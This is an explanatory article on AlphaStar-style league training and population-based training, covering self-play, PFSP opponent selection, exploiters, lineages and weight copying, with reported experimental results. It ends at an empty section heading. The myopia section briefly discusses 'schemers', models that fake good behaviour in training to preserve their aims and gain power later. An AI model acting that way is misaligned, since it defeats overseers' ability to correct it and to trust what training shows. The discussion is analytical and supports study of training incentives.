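# League training and population-based selection in AlphaStar-style systems: what selection over lineages rewards

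## What are episodes, lineages and outer loops?

League training teaches AI agents to play competitive games by having them play one another, saved copies of their earlier versions, and opponents trained to find their weaknesses. The best-known example is AlphaStar, a 2019 DeepMind system that plays the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it reached a rating above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Population-based training is a related technique in which many networks train in parallel and copies of the strong ones periodically overwrite the weak ones. Both techniques add a second, slower process to ordinary learning. Ordinary learning adjusts an agent slightly after each batch of games, while the slower process determines whether whole agents are saved,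 copied or overwritten.

### Learning inside an episode

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, and its environment (the game and any other players) responds and occasionally gives it a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is the rule, here a neural network, that turns its observations into a probability for each possible next action. An episode runs from a starting position to an ending, after which the environment resets. More exactly, it is the stretch of experience whose rewards reinforce an action. In AlphaStar, an episode is one game, with about ten minutes of play and thousands of actions.

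The bookkeeping is short. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return at time t as the sum of the rewards from that moment on:

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …, stopping at the last reward of the episode.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Once the episode is over, G is zero by definition. A policy-gradient method then uses G to change the network's weights, written θ. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, plays out an episode and (with γ at 1) makes one change for each action a that the agent took in a situation s:

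θ ← θ + η · G(t) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave that action, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely next time. The return determines how far the weights move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. The learning rate η keeps the steps small.

This sum leaves out rewards from before the action and rewards from after the episode. Earlier rewards can be dropped because an action cannot change the past. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, an appendix to a teaching course, proves that the terms for these rewards average out to zero, so they add only noise. Leaving out rewards from after the episode is a choice about where to stop counting. It does no harm if episodes are separate, which is the usual assumption. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*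 (2025) states it as one episode having no effect on the environment dynamics of the next. The assumption is less reliable when agents train against each other, because the opponent in game 500 may be a product of games 1 to 499.

AlphaStar's main reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given at the end of the game with no discount. An early scouting move and the final attack therefore have the same return. Unlike basic REINFORCE, the full algorithm also compares results with a running prediction of who will win and adds smaller rewards for following strategies sampled from human games. None of these parts carries credit past the end of the game.

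### Self-play and its circles

A learner needs opponents, and the easiest one to get is itself. In self-play, one policy plays both sides. In chess, for instance, the same network can play Black if the program swaps the two sides' pieces in its input. The learner can treat the opponent as part of the environment, so ordinary single-agent methods apply. The opponent also improves as the learner does. This matters because when the learner wins nearly every game whatever it does, the gradient shrinks towards zero, so it learns almost nothing from a much weaker opponent.

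Self-play assumes that if each new version beats the one before it, it also beats all the earlier ones, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) spell out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If a learner always plays rock, training against its latest self turns it into a paper player, because paper is the best reply to rock. The next round turns it into a scissors player, and the third turns it back into a rock player. Each new version beats the previous one, yet after three rounds the learner is back where it began.

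Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric, zero-sum game between two players splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Most games have both. In the transitive part, every agent has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the result. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins and losses against different opponents exactly balance, so no agent is better than any other on average. Self-play raises agents' ratings in the transitive part but can cycle without progress in the cyclic part. The paper lists StarCraft and poker among the games where such cycles often arise.

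The classic remedy is fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's whole record of past moves instead of the latest one. If the record in rock-paper-scissors begins with a single rock, the best reply is paper. The record is then half rock and half paper, and paper is still best because it wins half the time and ties the rest. After that second paper, scissors is an equally good reply. From then on the player repeats each choice for longer and longer runs, and the record drifts towards a third of each. When both players use that even mix, they are at the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The average over all past choices converges even though the latest choice keeps changing for ever.

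Fictitious self-play extends the idea to learning agents, which cannot look up a best reply. In Heinrich and Silver's *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016), reinforcement learning finds an approximate best reply, and supervised learning tracks the average strategy. More recent methods skip the supervised step and draw a past version of the agent at random as the opponent for each game. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a uniform form, in which the tenth version plays each of its nine predecessors with probability 1/9. The weights can also be unequal, so that a learner more often plays recent versions or, as in AlphaStar's league, versions that beat it.

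In a DeepMind test on a cut-down version of AlphaStar, training against past versions helped an agent keep beating them but left it weaker overall. Vinyals and colleagues compared several ways of choosing opponents, using one map, one match-up and no exploiters (agents that hunt for weaknesses). Plain self-play reached 1,519 on the Elo scale used in chess, while uniform fictitious self-play, which picks past versions with equal probability, reached only 1,143. However, the self-play agent's win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with 69% for fictitious self-play. Fictitious self-play probably had the lower rating because an agent learns little from games against opponents it has long been able to beat. AlphaStar's designers ended up combining self-play with games against selected past opponents.

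### Two loops and a family tree

In everything described so far, an agent plays, collects rewards and changes its weights. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls this the inner loop when a second process, the outer loop, runs around it. The outer loop takes the results of the inner loop as its data and acts on them at a slower pace. The interval is the amount of inner-loop training between two of these actions. Krueger and colleagues are writing about meta-learning, where the outer loop searches for better ways to learn. For leagues, it is useful to extend "outer loop" to any slower process that decides which agents to copy, reset, keep or give new settings.

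An outer loop's effect depends heavily on what it can change. Many outer loops tune only hyperparameters, the settings of the learning process such as the learning rate, so they influence the trained weights only indirectly. Population-based training also copies the weights themselves, many times in one training run. Krueger and colleagues single out both the copying and its frequency, because an outer loop that copies weights can select directly for networks that behave in a certain way, regardless of how they came to behave that way.

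(The name is a trap. Murphy uses "population-based training" for any method that trains against a population of opponents, and lists AlphaStar under it. Playing against many networks does not by itself copy any of them.)

A lineage is a chain of network weights linked by training and copying, from a starting network to its latest descendants. Suppose four networks, A, B, C and D, each start with their own random weights. After one interval of training, A is the strongest and D the weakest, so the outer loop copies A's weights over D's. Four networks are still training, but D's lineage has ended and A's now has two branches, which will diverge as they play different games. After the next interval, the outer loop resets C to its starting weights, which discards everything C learned and begins a new branch from the same starting network. B's lineage still has one branch, because B has not been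 copied, overwritten or reset.

The two events in this tree differ in how they relate to selection. When A overwrites D, A's lineage grows at the expense of D's, and whatever A's weights do differently becomes twice as common. Resetting C removes a trained network without copying a rival into its place. A system could reset networks on a fixed schedule, regardless of performance, and no trait would spread as a result.

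### Myopia and where an episode ends

Murphy calls an agent completely myopic when its discount factor γ is 0, so that it pursues only the immediate reward. With larger values the agent looks further ahead. At ten steps per second, for example, a γ of 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds. People who work on AI safety often call an agent myopic if it gives no weight to consequences after the current episode, however carefully it plans within it. An agent could plan across an entire ten-minute StarCraft game, as AlphaStar's undiscounted reward encourages, and still be myopic in this second sense.

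Designers may want a myopic agent because it has no reason to sacrifice the present episode to influence later ones. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience, for instance by driving away users who are hard to predict. Changing the audience raises the score only later, so a learner that ignores later rewards has no incentive to do it. Designers therefore do not have to foresee each such trick and write a penalty for it.

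An agent that cares about later episodes has a reason to care about its own training, since training shapes what it will do in them. It might behave well for now so that its aims survive the next update. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith uses the word "schemers" for models that fake good behaviour in training to get power later. They differ from other models partly because their goals extend beyond the episode.

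Myopia is a modest safeguard, though, because removing the incentive for a behaviour does not prevent it. A recommender may still drive users away by accident. Krueger and colleagues also warn that myopia is harder to build than it looks. Setting γ to 0, or stopping the return at the end of the game, makes one part of the training process short-sighted, but other parts may not be.

The two loops can favour different moves. Suppose an outer loop compares agents after every thousand games and copies the best. In game 1, an agent makes a move that loses the game but improves its chances in the next 999. The inner loop gives that move a return of −1, and the later wins add nothing to it. Each time the agent tries the move, the gradient makes it a little less likely. The outer loop's comparison includes the other 999 games, so if it goes by total wins, it may well copy the agent, along with whatever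 in its weights produced the move. A slower process can therefore select agents on their results over thousands of games even when every gradient stops at the end of a game. A thousand games is a small number here, since each of AlphaStar's learning agents played 16,000 matches at once and training lasted 44 days. Whether StarCraft offers any such move, and whether AlphaStar's outer loop copies agents at all, are separate factual questions.

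The standard way to ask where an episode ends is Carlsmith's distinction between the "intuitive episode" and the "incentivized episode". An intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as one game of chess. The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action to which training is directly sensitive. Training actively punishes a model for neglecting consequences within that span, and puts no direct pressure on it to care about anything later. The two often coincide, but calling a game an episode does not guarantee that they will, and an outer loop is one of the things that could make them differ.

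## How does AlphaStar's league train its agents?

AlphaStar's inner loop trains agents by reinforcement learning on individual games of StarCraft II. Its outer loop, the league, is a set of rules for choosing each agent's opponents, saving frozen copies of agents, and resetting some agents to their starting weights. The October 2019 league replaced the one used to train a preliminary version of AlphaStar, which DeepMind presented in January 2019.

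### A start from human games

Training begins with imitation, because random play would almost never produce a working strategy. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and the game is won or lost only after thousands of actions. For each of StarCraft's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg, which have different units and buildings), Vinyals and colleagues trained a network to predict the human player's next action in 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22% of the human ranking. They then fine-tuned the networks on 16,000 games that much stronger players had won. The resulting supervised agents were better than 84% of human players before any reinforcement learning.

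The network also takes in a summary of a strategy, called z. Each z lists the first 20 units and buildings from a human game, plus the kinds of unit, building and upgrade that appeared in it. The network learns what sort of play goes with a given z by imitating human games. Changing z later leads it to try a different opening, so one network can play many strategies. The team left z blank in a tenth of the imitation training so that the network could also play without one.

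Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to win more games. The main reward is an undiscounted +1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game for a win, draw or loss. Main agents (the ones meant for final use) also earn smaller rewards for following the strategy in z, for instance when their build order needs few edits to match the human one. Each type of extra reward applies only a quarter of the time.

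Training penalizes every agent for departing from the supervised policy. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is zero when they give every action the same probability and increases as those probabilities move apart. An agent can still learn a move that humans rarely make, but only if the move wins enough games to outweigh the penalty.

Human data made a large difference. In cut-down experiments on one map, in Protoss-versus-Protoss games, training without any human data reached an Elo rating of only 149, on a scale where a bot that never acts has 0 and the game's built-in Elite bot has 603. Starting from the supervised weights raised the rating to 1,020, adding the KL penalty raised it to 1,400, and adding z raised it to 1,540. The supervised agent was rated 936, so reinforcement learning without the penalty added only 84 points.

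AlphaStar's running prediction of who will win comes from a value function, V, which the system trains alongside the policy. One part of the training, the "upgoing policy update", uses V to move the weights in this direction:

ρ(t) · (G(t) − V(s(t))) · ∇ log π(a(t) | s(t))

For the win-or-loss reward, G(t) is the result of the game if every later action looked at least as good as the agent's average. If a later action looked worse, the algorithm instead uses V's prediction for the position at that point. A good opening therefore still gets credit even if the agent blunders five minutes later. The factor ρ(t), which is at most 1, gives less weight to actions that the policy has become less likely to take since the game was played.

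### Twelve learners and 900 players

The league trained twelve agents, called learners, at the same time for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips. From time to time, the system saved a copy of a learner as a player, which was not trained further and served only as an opponent. By the end, the league had almost 900 players.

Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. A main agent is meant to beat every other agent. A main exploiter only has to beat the main agents, and a league exploiter looks for strategies that no agent in the league can handle. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws in the player's game, without trying to become good all-round players themselves.

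Apart from the rewards tied to z, the three types of agent differ only in which opponents they play and in the rules for saving and resetting each type. Many matches use prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which picks past players as opponents with a probability that depends on how often the learner beats them.

| Learner | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Reset to the supervised weights |
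|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents (3) | 35% self-play; 50% PFSP over all past players; 15% PFSP over forgotten main-agent players and past main exploiters | Every 2×10⁹ steps | Never |
| Main exploiters (3) | The current main agents; while winning under 20% of games, PFSP over past main-agent players half the time | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4×10⁹ steps | Always, after each copy |
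| League exploiters (6) | PFSP over all past players | On beating all players in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2×10⁹ steps | 25% chance after each copy |

A step is one decision by the agent. Each learner processes about 50,000 steps a second, so 2×10⁹ steps take around 11 hours. In *TStarBot-X*, a paper on a StarCraft system that Tencent modelled on AlphaStar, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) calculate that a main exploiter started over about once a day and a league exploiter about every two days.

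Self-play in this league means games among the three current main agents, so the Protoss agent plays the latest Terran and Zerg agents as well as itself. The 15% share guards against forgetting by matching the learner with past versions of the main agents that it can no longer beat, and with past main exploiters. If none of these players gives the learner trouble, those games become self-play too.

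Late in training, a main exploiter starts each run as a decent imitator of humans, and the current main agents beat it easily. While it wins fewer than a fifth of its games, half its matches are against older snapshots of the main agents, which are closer to its own level. Suppose it then finds an early attack that the main agents handle badly. It spends its games on the current main agents, gets better at the attack, and eventually beats all three of them more than 70% of the time. A frozen copy that can still use the attack then joins the league, while the learner's weights are reset to the human imitator it started as, erasing what it learned during the run. The main agents keep playing the copy until they can beat it.

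Vinyals and colleagues reset exploiters to encourage diversity, always returning them to the supervised weights. An exploiter doesn't have to be robust, so a newly reset one can quickly learn a specialist strategy that would fail against most other opponents. These rules never copy a more successful learner's weights to another learner.

A central program called the coordinator runs the outer loop. It keeps a running estimate of how often each agent beats each player, which PFSP depends on. It also chooses the matches and triggers the resets.

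### Choosing opponents by win rate

Under PFSP, a learner A meets a frozen player B, out of a set of candidates, with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]), where the sum runs over all candidates C.

The function f turns the learner's win rate x against an opponent into a weight. By default it is (1 − x)^p, where p is positive. An opponent the learner always beats gets a weight of zero, and the weight rises as the win rate falls. A larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. The alternative is x(1 − x), which is largest for an opponent the learner beats half the time and zero for one it always or never beats.

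Take four past players whom the learner beats in 100%, 90%, 50% and 20% of games, and let p be 2. The default weights are 0, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each by the total gives the share of games:

| Learner's win rate | Uniform choice | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 32% |

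Each player's share of the games changes as the learner improves. If practice raises the learner's win rate against the hardest player from 20% to 50%, the default rule splits almost all the games evenly between the last two players. If the learner later starts losing to the player it now always beats, the rule starts selecting that player again.

The default rule gives more weight to a learner's worst match-up than to its average win rate. Suppose an agent beats nineteen players 95% of the time and always loses to a twentieth, for an average win rate of 90%. Uniform sampling would give the twentieth player only 5% of the games, so those losses would have little effect on the agent's training. With p at 2, PFSP gives that player about 95% of the games. This is useful in a league with exploiters, where a newly discovered counter-strategy may belong to a single strong player among hundreds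 of ordinary ones.

Favoring hard opponents can also hinder training, because a learner with no chance of winning loses whatever it does and has little to learn from. Main exploiters therefore use the weighting x(1 − x) when they play past main agents, and main agents switch to it when they are struggling.

### Do the exploiters help?

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league separately, in the same reduced setting as the human-data experiments. The tests ran for at most 10¹⁰ steps, which would take a little over two days at the full league's speed. They compared self-play, uniform fictitious self-play, PFSP, and an even mixture of self-play and PFSP. In the last column, a lower number means more forgetting.

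| Opponents | Elo | Win rate against most difficult past version |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | about 70% |
| Uniform fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |

PFSP made agents 130 points stronger than uniform sampling did, with about the same amount of forgetting, but PFSP alone still produced far weaker agents than self-play. Mixing the two made agents only 21 points stronger than self-play alone did. The main benefit of mixing was that agents forgot much less.

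Adding main exploiters to a league of main agents raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The combined gain was much bigger than the gain from adding PFSP to self-play.

Relative population performance compares whole leagues. It is calculated from the win rates between every agent in one league and every agent in the other, and equals the first league's expected result when each league plays the mixture of its own agents that is hardest to exploit. Two equal leagues would each get 50%. The league of main agents scored 6%, adding main exploiters raised the score to 35%, and adding league exploiters raised it to 62%. Part of this increase probably comes from the exploiters' own strategies, since the exploiters belong to the population being scored. The Elo figures are better evidence that the main agents improved.

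The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. The opponents used for the Elo test included 20 league exploiters from the full league, which may favour main agents that trained against similar opponents. Each exploiter also needs its own computing power, so a league with exploiters uses more in total. And the comparison covers only two days on one map, while the full run lasted 44 days on four maps with three races. Still, both measures rise substantially at each step.

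Vinyals and colleagues also matched the league's players from the full run against one another and counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which every win rate was at least 70%. They found around 3,000,000 cycles that included at least one exploiter and around 200 that included only main agents.

Most players were exploiters, which explains some of that gap but can't explain most of it. Main agents were three of the twelve learners. If they supplied a quarter of the players, about one in 64 possible trios would contain only main agents, but only about one in 15,000 cycles did. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and they also beat the exploiters. In the terms of Balduzzi and colleagues, the main agents' games with one another were nearly transitive, and almost all the cycles involved exploiters.

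The main agents also kept improving throughout the run against opponents from outside the league. The team had trained these opponents separately on 17 particular strategies, such as an early attack with flying units, and held them back for testing. Meanwhile, the main exploiters did worse and worse. Vinyals and colleagues took both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming robust.

### When exploiters stop finding weaknesses

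Main exploiters may do worse over time because the main agent has few weaknesses left, or because they have too little time to find them. Each exploiter has about a day to go from imitating humans to beating an agent that has been training for weeks.

AlphaStar played its games against humans anonymously, so opponents could not study it over repeated games. Vinyals and colleagues note that this test did not directly measure how exploitable it was. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reviewed the published recordings and found Grandmaster players easily beating AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds defensive turrets near the enemy base at the very start of the game.

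Huang and colleagues, who also work at Tencent, then rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters became less able to beat the main agent as training went on. They compared it with their own system, ROA-Star, after ten days of training with equal resources. The rebuilt AlphaStar's main agent won an average of 70% of its games against all the players in the two leagues, but only 1% against its toughest opponent. ROA-Star's main agent averaged 84% and won at least 44% against each opponent. So at least in this copy, the main agent still had serious weaknesses even though its exploiters were failing. The copy had far less computing power and training time than the original, whose exploiters may well have been better. Still, I think the cannon rush games make the problem hard to dismiss.

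ROA-Star addresses this problem by guiding the search of some of its exploiters. AlphaStar's exploiters play without z and have to explore the whole space of strategies from their starting point. Huang and colleagues kept some of these and added two other kinds. An exploiter of either kind trains on a single z until its next reset. "Exploitative" exploiters take a z with which the main agent already wins often and improve how they play it. They reset to the main agent's latest weights instead of the supervised ones, so they start as strong as their target. "Explorative" exploiters take a z that the main agent carries out badly, start from the supervised weights, and earn a reward for each correct item in the build order up to the first mistake.

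In five-day tests, exploiters with a randomly chosen z made the main agent more robust, and exploiters with a targeted z made it more robust still. ROA-Star also learned to predict what the opponent was building and earned rewards for scouting, so its exploiters do not explain all of its improvement over AlphaStar. Three professional players each played 20 games against ROA-Star to look for weaknesses. Its win rate dropped as they got to know it, but it won 12 games against one of them and 10 against each of the others.

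Han and colleagues had a more severe version of the same problem three years earlier. Their hardware generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and processed them at 1/30. When they ran a small copy of AlphaStar's league, with one main agent and four exploiters, the main agent settled within days on one of two early Zerg attacks. Giving the exploiters as many steps as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days per run. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, which never reset, and they fell further behind as training continued.

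Their solution was to let exploiters inherit weights from earlier exploiters. At the end of a training period of roughly 12 hours, an "adaptive evolutionary" exploiter resumes from an earlier exploiter snapshot that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the current main agent. Only snapshots that no later exploiter has continued from are eligible, and the one with the win rate closest to 50% is chosen. If none qualifies, the exploiter starts over from its supervised weights. Unlike AlphaStar's resets, this rule copies trained weights based on results, so some lines of exploiters continue and others end.

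In a week-long comparison, the new league's main agents were more robust than those from the small copy of AlphaStar's league. The new league also used exploiters that started from networks fine-tuned on particular human strategies, so the benefit of inheritance alone is unclear. A penalty that kept each agent close to its own previous snapshot produced another large gain. After 57 days, the full system, with all these changes and some hand-written rules, won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players.

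### Leagues without exploiters

Several systems from 2026 keep the pool of past opponents but drop the exploiters. The simplest is described in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), where a single learner trains partly against scripted bots and partly against a pool of frozen policies. A snapshot of the learner joins the pool every 200 updates, and PFSP picks the next opponent after each game.

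For drone racing, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, draw three-quarters of the learner's opponents from its own earlier versions, favouring recent ones. The rest come from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of the pool's policies learned to fly the course alone and ignore other drones, which makes them fast and dangerous. The other sixteen come from a run in which four agents learned together. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, agents trained only against their past selves had a completion rate of about 80% and an average lap of 5.06 seconds. Adding the fixed pool improved completion and cut the average lap to 4.96 seconds. Like an exploiter, the pool exposes the learner to behaviour it would not meet in self-play, but the pool cannot adapt to the learner's weaknesses.

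*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trains a poker agent using a league of fixed size, a design taken from the earlier agent AlphaHoldem. At regular intervals, the current agent plays every member, and if its Elo rating is higher than the lowest-rated member's, a copy of the agent replaces that member. AlphaStar's league instead keeps adding players and uses PFSP to skip the easy ones. The poker league's rule selects only among frozen opponents, based on their performance, and the learner keeps its weights whichever member is replaced.

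Agents in a league that discards weak opponents also lose the chance to practise against bad play, which matters in poker because they can win money by exploiting it. Murgoci and colleagues therefore added hand-made weak opponents and a separate store of the agent's past versions. They combined these with a network that can read earlier hands against the same opponent. In a small version of poker, the resulting agent won about 1.0 big blinds per hand against weak players (the big blind is the standard unit of betting), while an AlphaHoldem-style agent that trained only in the league won about 0.5.

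Fighting games are useful for testing how robust these methods make an agent, because they need little enough compute that researchers can train a new opponent against each finished agent. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) ran this test in a minimalist fighting game. Its PFSP agents, which trained against their own past checkpoints, outperformed agents from all three other methods in direct play. But newly trained opponents did not exploit them significantly less than they exploited agents from ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers tuned the methods only lightly, so the ranking could change with more tuning.

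Exploiters do not solve this either, at least at a modest scale. In *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models*, Ding (2026) tested an AlphaStar-style league on Street Fighter, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. The league's best agents reached Elo ratings of 1,682 on the left and 1,503 on the right, compared with 1,079 and 1,150 for uniform fictitious self-play, although the league trained for more than twice as many steps. Ding then froze the best agents and trained a fresh opponent against each. The opponents trained against the league's agents eventually won 94% of the time on both sides. Human players also found a fairly reliable way to beat the agents in the study, by staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

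## How does population-based training decide which agents to copy?

Population-based training (PBT) replaces a weak network with a copy of a strong one, unlike the resets in AlphaStar's league. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) introduced the method to tune hyperparameters, which otherwise tends to take many separate training runs. The simplest alternative, random search, trains many networks side by side with different settings and keeps the best one at the end. PBT begins the same way but copies strong networks during training, so more of the computing power goes to networks that are already doing well.

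### One round with ten agents

Every network in the population repeats the same cycle:

1. It trains for one interval by ordinary gradient updates, using its own hyperparameters.
2. It gets a fitness, the score by which the outer loop ranks agents. In the reinforcement-learning experiments this was the average reward over the last ten episodes.
3. In the copy step, a network in the bottom 20% picks one of the top 20% at random and takes over that network's weights and hyperparameters.
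4. In the mutation step, a network that has just copied another multiplies each hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random. It leaves the weights as they are.

The paper calls the copy step "exploit" and the mutation step "explore", terms unrelated to AlphaStar's exploiters. An interval lasted between one and ten million steps of play. The networks don't have to stop at the same time, because each one's score is compared with the others' latest scores when its own interval ends.

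Here is one round with invented scores. The only hyperparameter is the learning rate, in units of 0.0001.

| Agent | Score | Learning rate | After the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 81 | 3.0 | No change |
| G | 77 | 5.0 | No change |
| F | 70 | 2.0 | No change |
| J | 66 | 6.0 | No change |
| A | 62 | 1.0 | No change |
| I | 58 | 8.0 | No change |
| D | 55 | 4.0 | No change |
| B | 48 | 10.0 | No change |
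| E | 31 | 20.0 | G's weights, learning rate 5.0 × 0.8 = 4.0 |
| H | 22 | 0.5 | C's weights, learning rate 3.0 × 1.2 = 3.6 |

E and H each copy either C or G, and both could have copied C. Selection depends only on rank, so C would not be copied more often if it led by forty points instead of four. B keeps its weights because two agents ranked below it.

Jaderberg and colleagues also tried a rule without a ranking, in which an agent compares itself with one random other agent. It copies the other agent if that agent's average is higher and a statistical test suggests the gap is more than noise. Across the game experiments, PBT did better than random search with the same number of networks. It raised the average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on DeepMind Lab's 3D tasks, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on small StarCraft II exercises.

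### Copies inherit what their parents learned

Suppose C leads because it found a shortcut through a maze by chance during the last interval. H now takes the shortcut too, starting with its next game, although it didn't learn to do so from its own experience. In biology, offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Evolutionary algorithms that pass on learned weights are often called Lamarckian, after the naturalist who thought that animals pass on acquired traits.

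H also inherits every other habit in C's weights, including habits that did nothing for C's score. The copy step doesn't depend on why C scored well, which may have been because of a good learning rate or luck. Jaderberg and colleagues count the spreading of luck as one of the method's strengths, because one agent's discovery soon benefits the whole population.

One experiment, with 20 agents on four DeepMind Lab levels, tested how much inheriting weights matters by switching off parts of the method. In one version, agents copied and mutated only hyperparameters. In another, they copied only weights and kept their original hyperparameters.

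| Level | Random search | Hyperparameters only | Weights only | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Watermaze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Full PBT beat random search on all four levels. Copying weights alone helped on two and hurt on two. Copying hyperparameters alone did even worse, perhaps because hyperparameters that suit one network at its stage of training may not suit another. Four levels is a small sample, but the benefit seems to come from copying the weights and hyperparameters together.

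A cleaner test of inheritance gives every agent the same fixed hyperparameters, so that copying can spread only weights. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, with 32 agents learning to move simulated bodies. Copying weights alone helped on a running task and a walking task, where the population ended up better than 32 agents trained independently with the same settings. On other tasks, plain PBT could fall behind the independent agents because repeated copying had made the population too uniform, which is one form of the greediness PBT is known for.

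### Founders can only disappear

Each copy has one parent, and no new randomly initialized networks join after training begins, so the number of founders with surviving descendants can fall but never rise. In the example, it fell from ten to eight in one round.

Jaderberg and colleagues drew complete family trees for two experiments, one on Atari games and one on generating images. In each, all the networks at the end of training descended from a single founder. Several large families had survived for a long time before that, so the population explored alternatives. In the image experiment, almost every network scored better than its parent. In the Atari experiment, some networks scored far worse than their parents even late in training, which they attribute to the instability of reinforcement learning.

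A single surviving founder is weak evidence that this founder was the best, because chance alone would eventually produce the same result. If every overwrite picked both the network to delete and the network to copy at random, a population of ten would all descend from one founder after 81 overwrites on average. Selection normally makes this happen sooner and makes better founders more likely to survive.

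Small populations lose variety quickly, which lowers their scores. The table compares the scores of the best agents from random search and PBT, averaged over three runs.

| Atari game | 10 agents, random search | 10 agents, PBT | 80 agents, random search | 80 agents, PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 1,742 | 1,511 | 2,055 | 3,018 |
| Gravitar | 3,970 | 4,110 | 4,279 | 5,386 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,635 | 5,509 | 6,506 | 9,001 |
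| Enduro | 1,838 | 1,958 | 2,166 | 2,292 |

With ten agents, PBT did worse than random search on two games and slightly better on the other two. With 20 agents, it did better on all four, and Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains.

### Capture the Flag

Fitness in PBT can differ from the quantity that the gradient updates improve. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation networks, the inner loop used the ordinary training loss, while the outer loop ranked networks by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. An outer loop can also change the inner loop's reward. The clearest example in a game is an agent that many of the same researchers built next.

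In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in *Science* in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it home while the team's own flag is there. Players can also tag opponents to send them back to their base. The agents see only the pixels on their screen and the points they earn.

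The aim is to win, but winning is a poor reward for training because an agent takes 4,500 actions in a game and would learn from a single number at the end. The discount factor was 0.99 per step, at 15 steps per second, so rewards more than about seven seconds away count for little. A win one minute away would have about a ten-thousandth of its full value. Agents that trained by self-play with only this reward learned nothing.

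The solution was to give each agent its own internal reward for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent who is carrying it, or seeing a teammate score. With ρ(t) for the event at step t and w for the agent's table of rewards, the two loops have different objectives:

Inner loop: choose network weights that maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ · w(ρ(t)) over a game.

Outer loop: choose w and the hyperparameters that maximise the probability that the agent's team wins.

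The designers set by hand whether each event earned a reward or a penalty, and drew the starting size of each at random between 0.1 and 10. Mutation then multiplied these values, so it could change how much an event counted but could not turn a reward into a penalty. The outer loop also adjusted the learning rate, the weights of several auxiliary training tasks and, in the full agent, the pace of a slower part of the network that carries information over longer stretches of play.

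The outer loop used the results of the agents' games against one another as the fitness, because fitness had to be measured the same way for all 30 agents. Internal rewards did not allow this, since an agent that doubled every number in its reward table would collect twice the reward while playing no better.

### Who plays whom, and who copies whom

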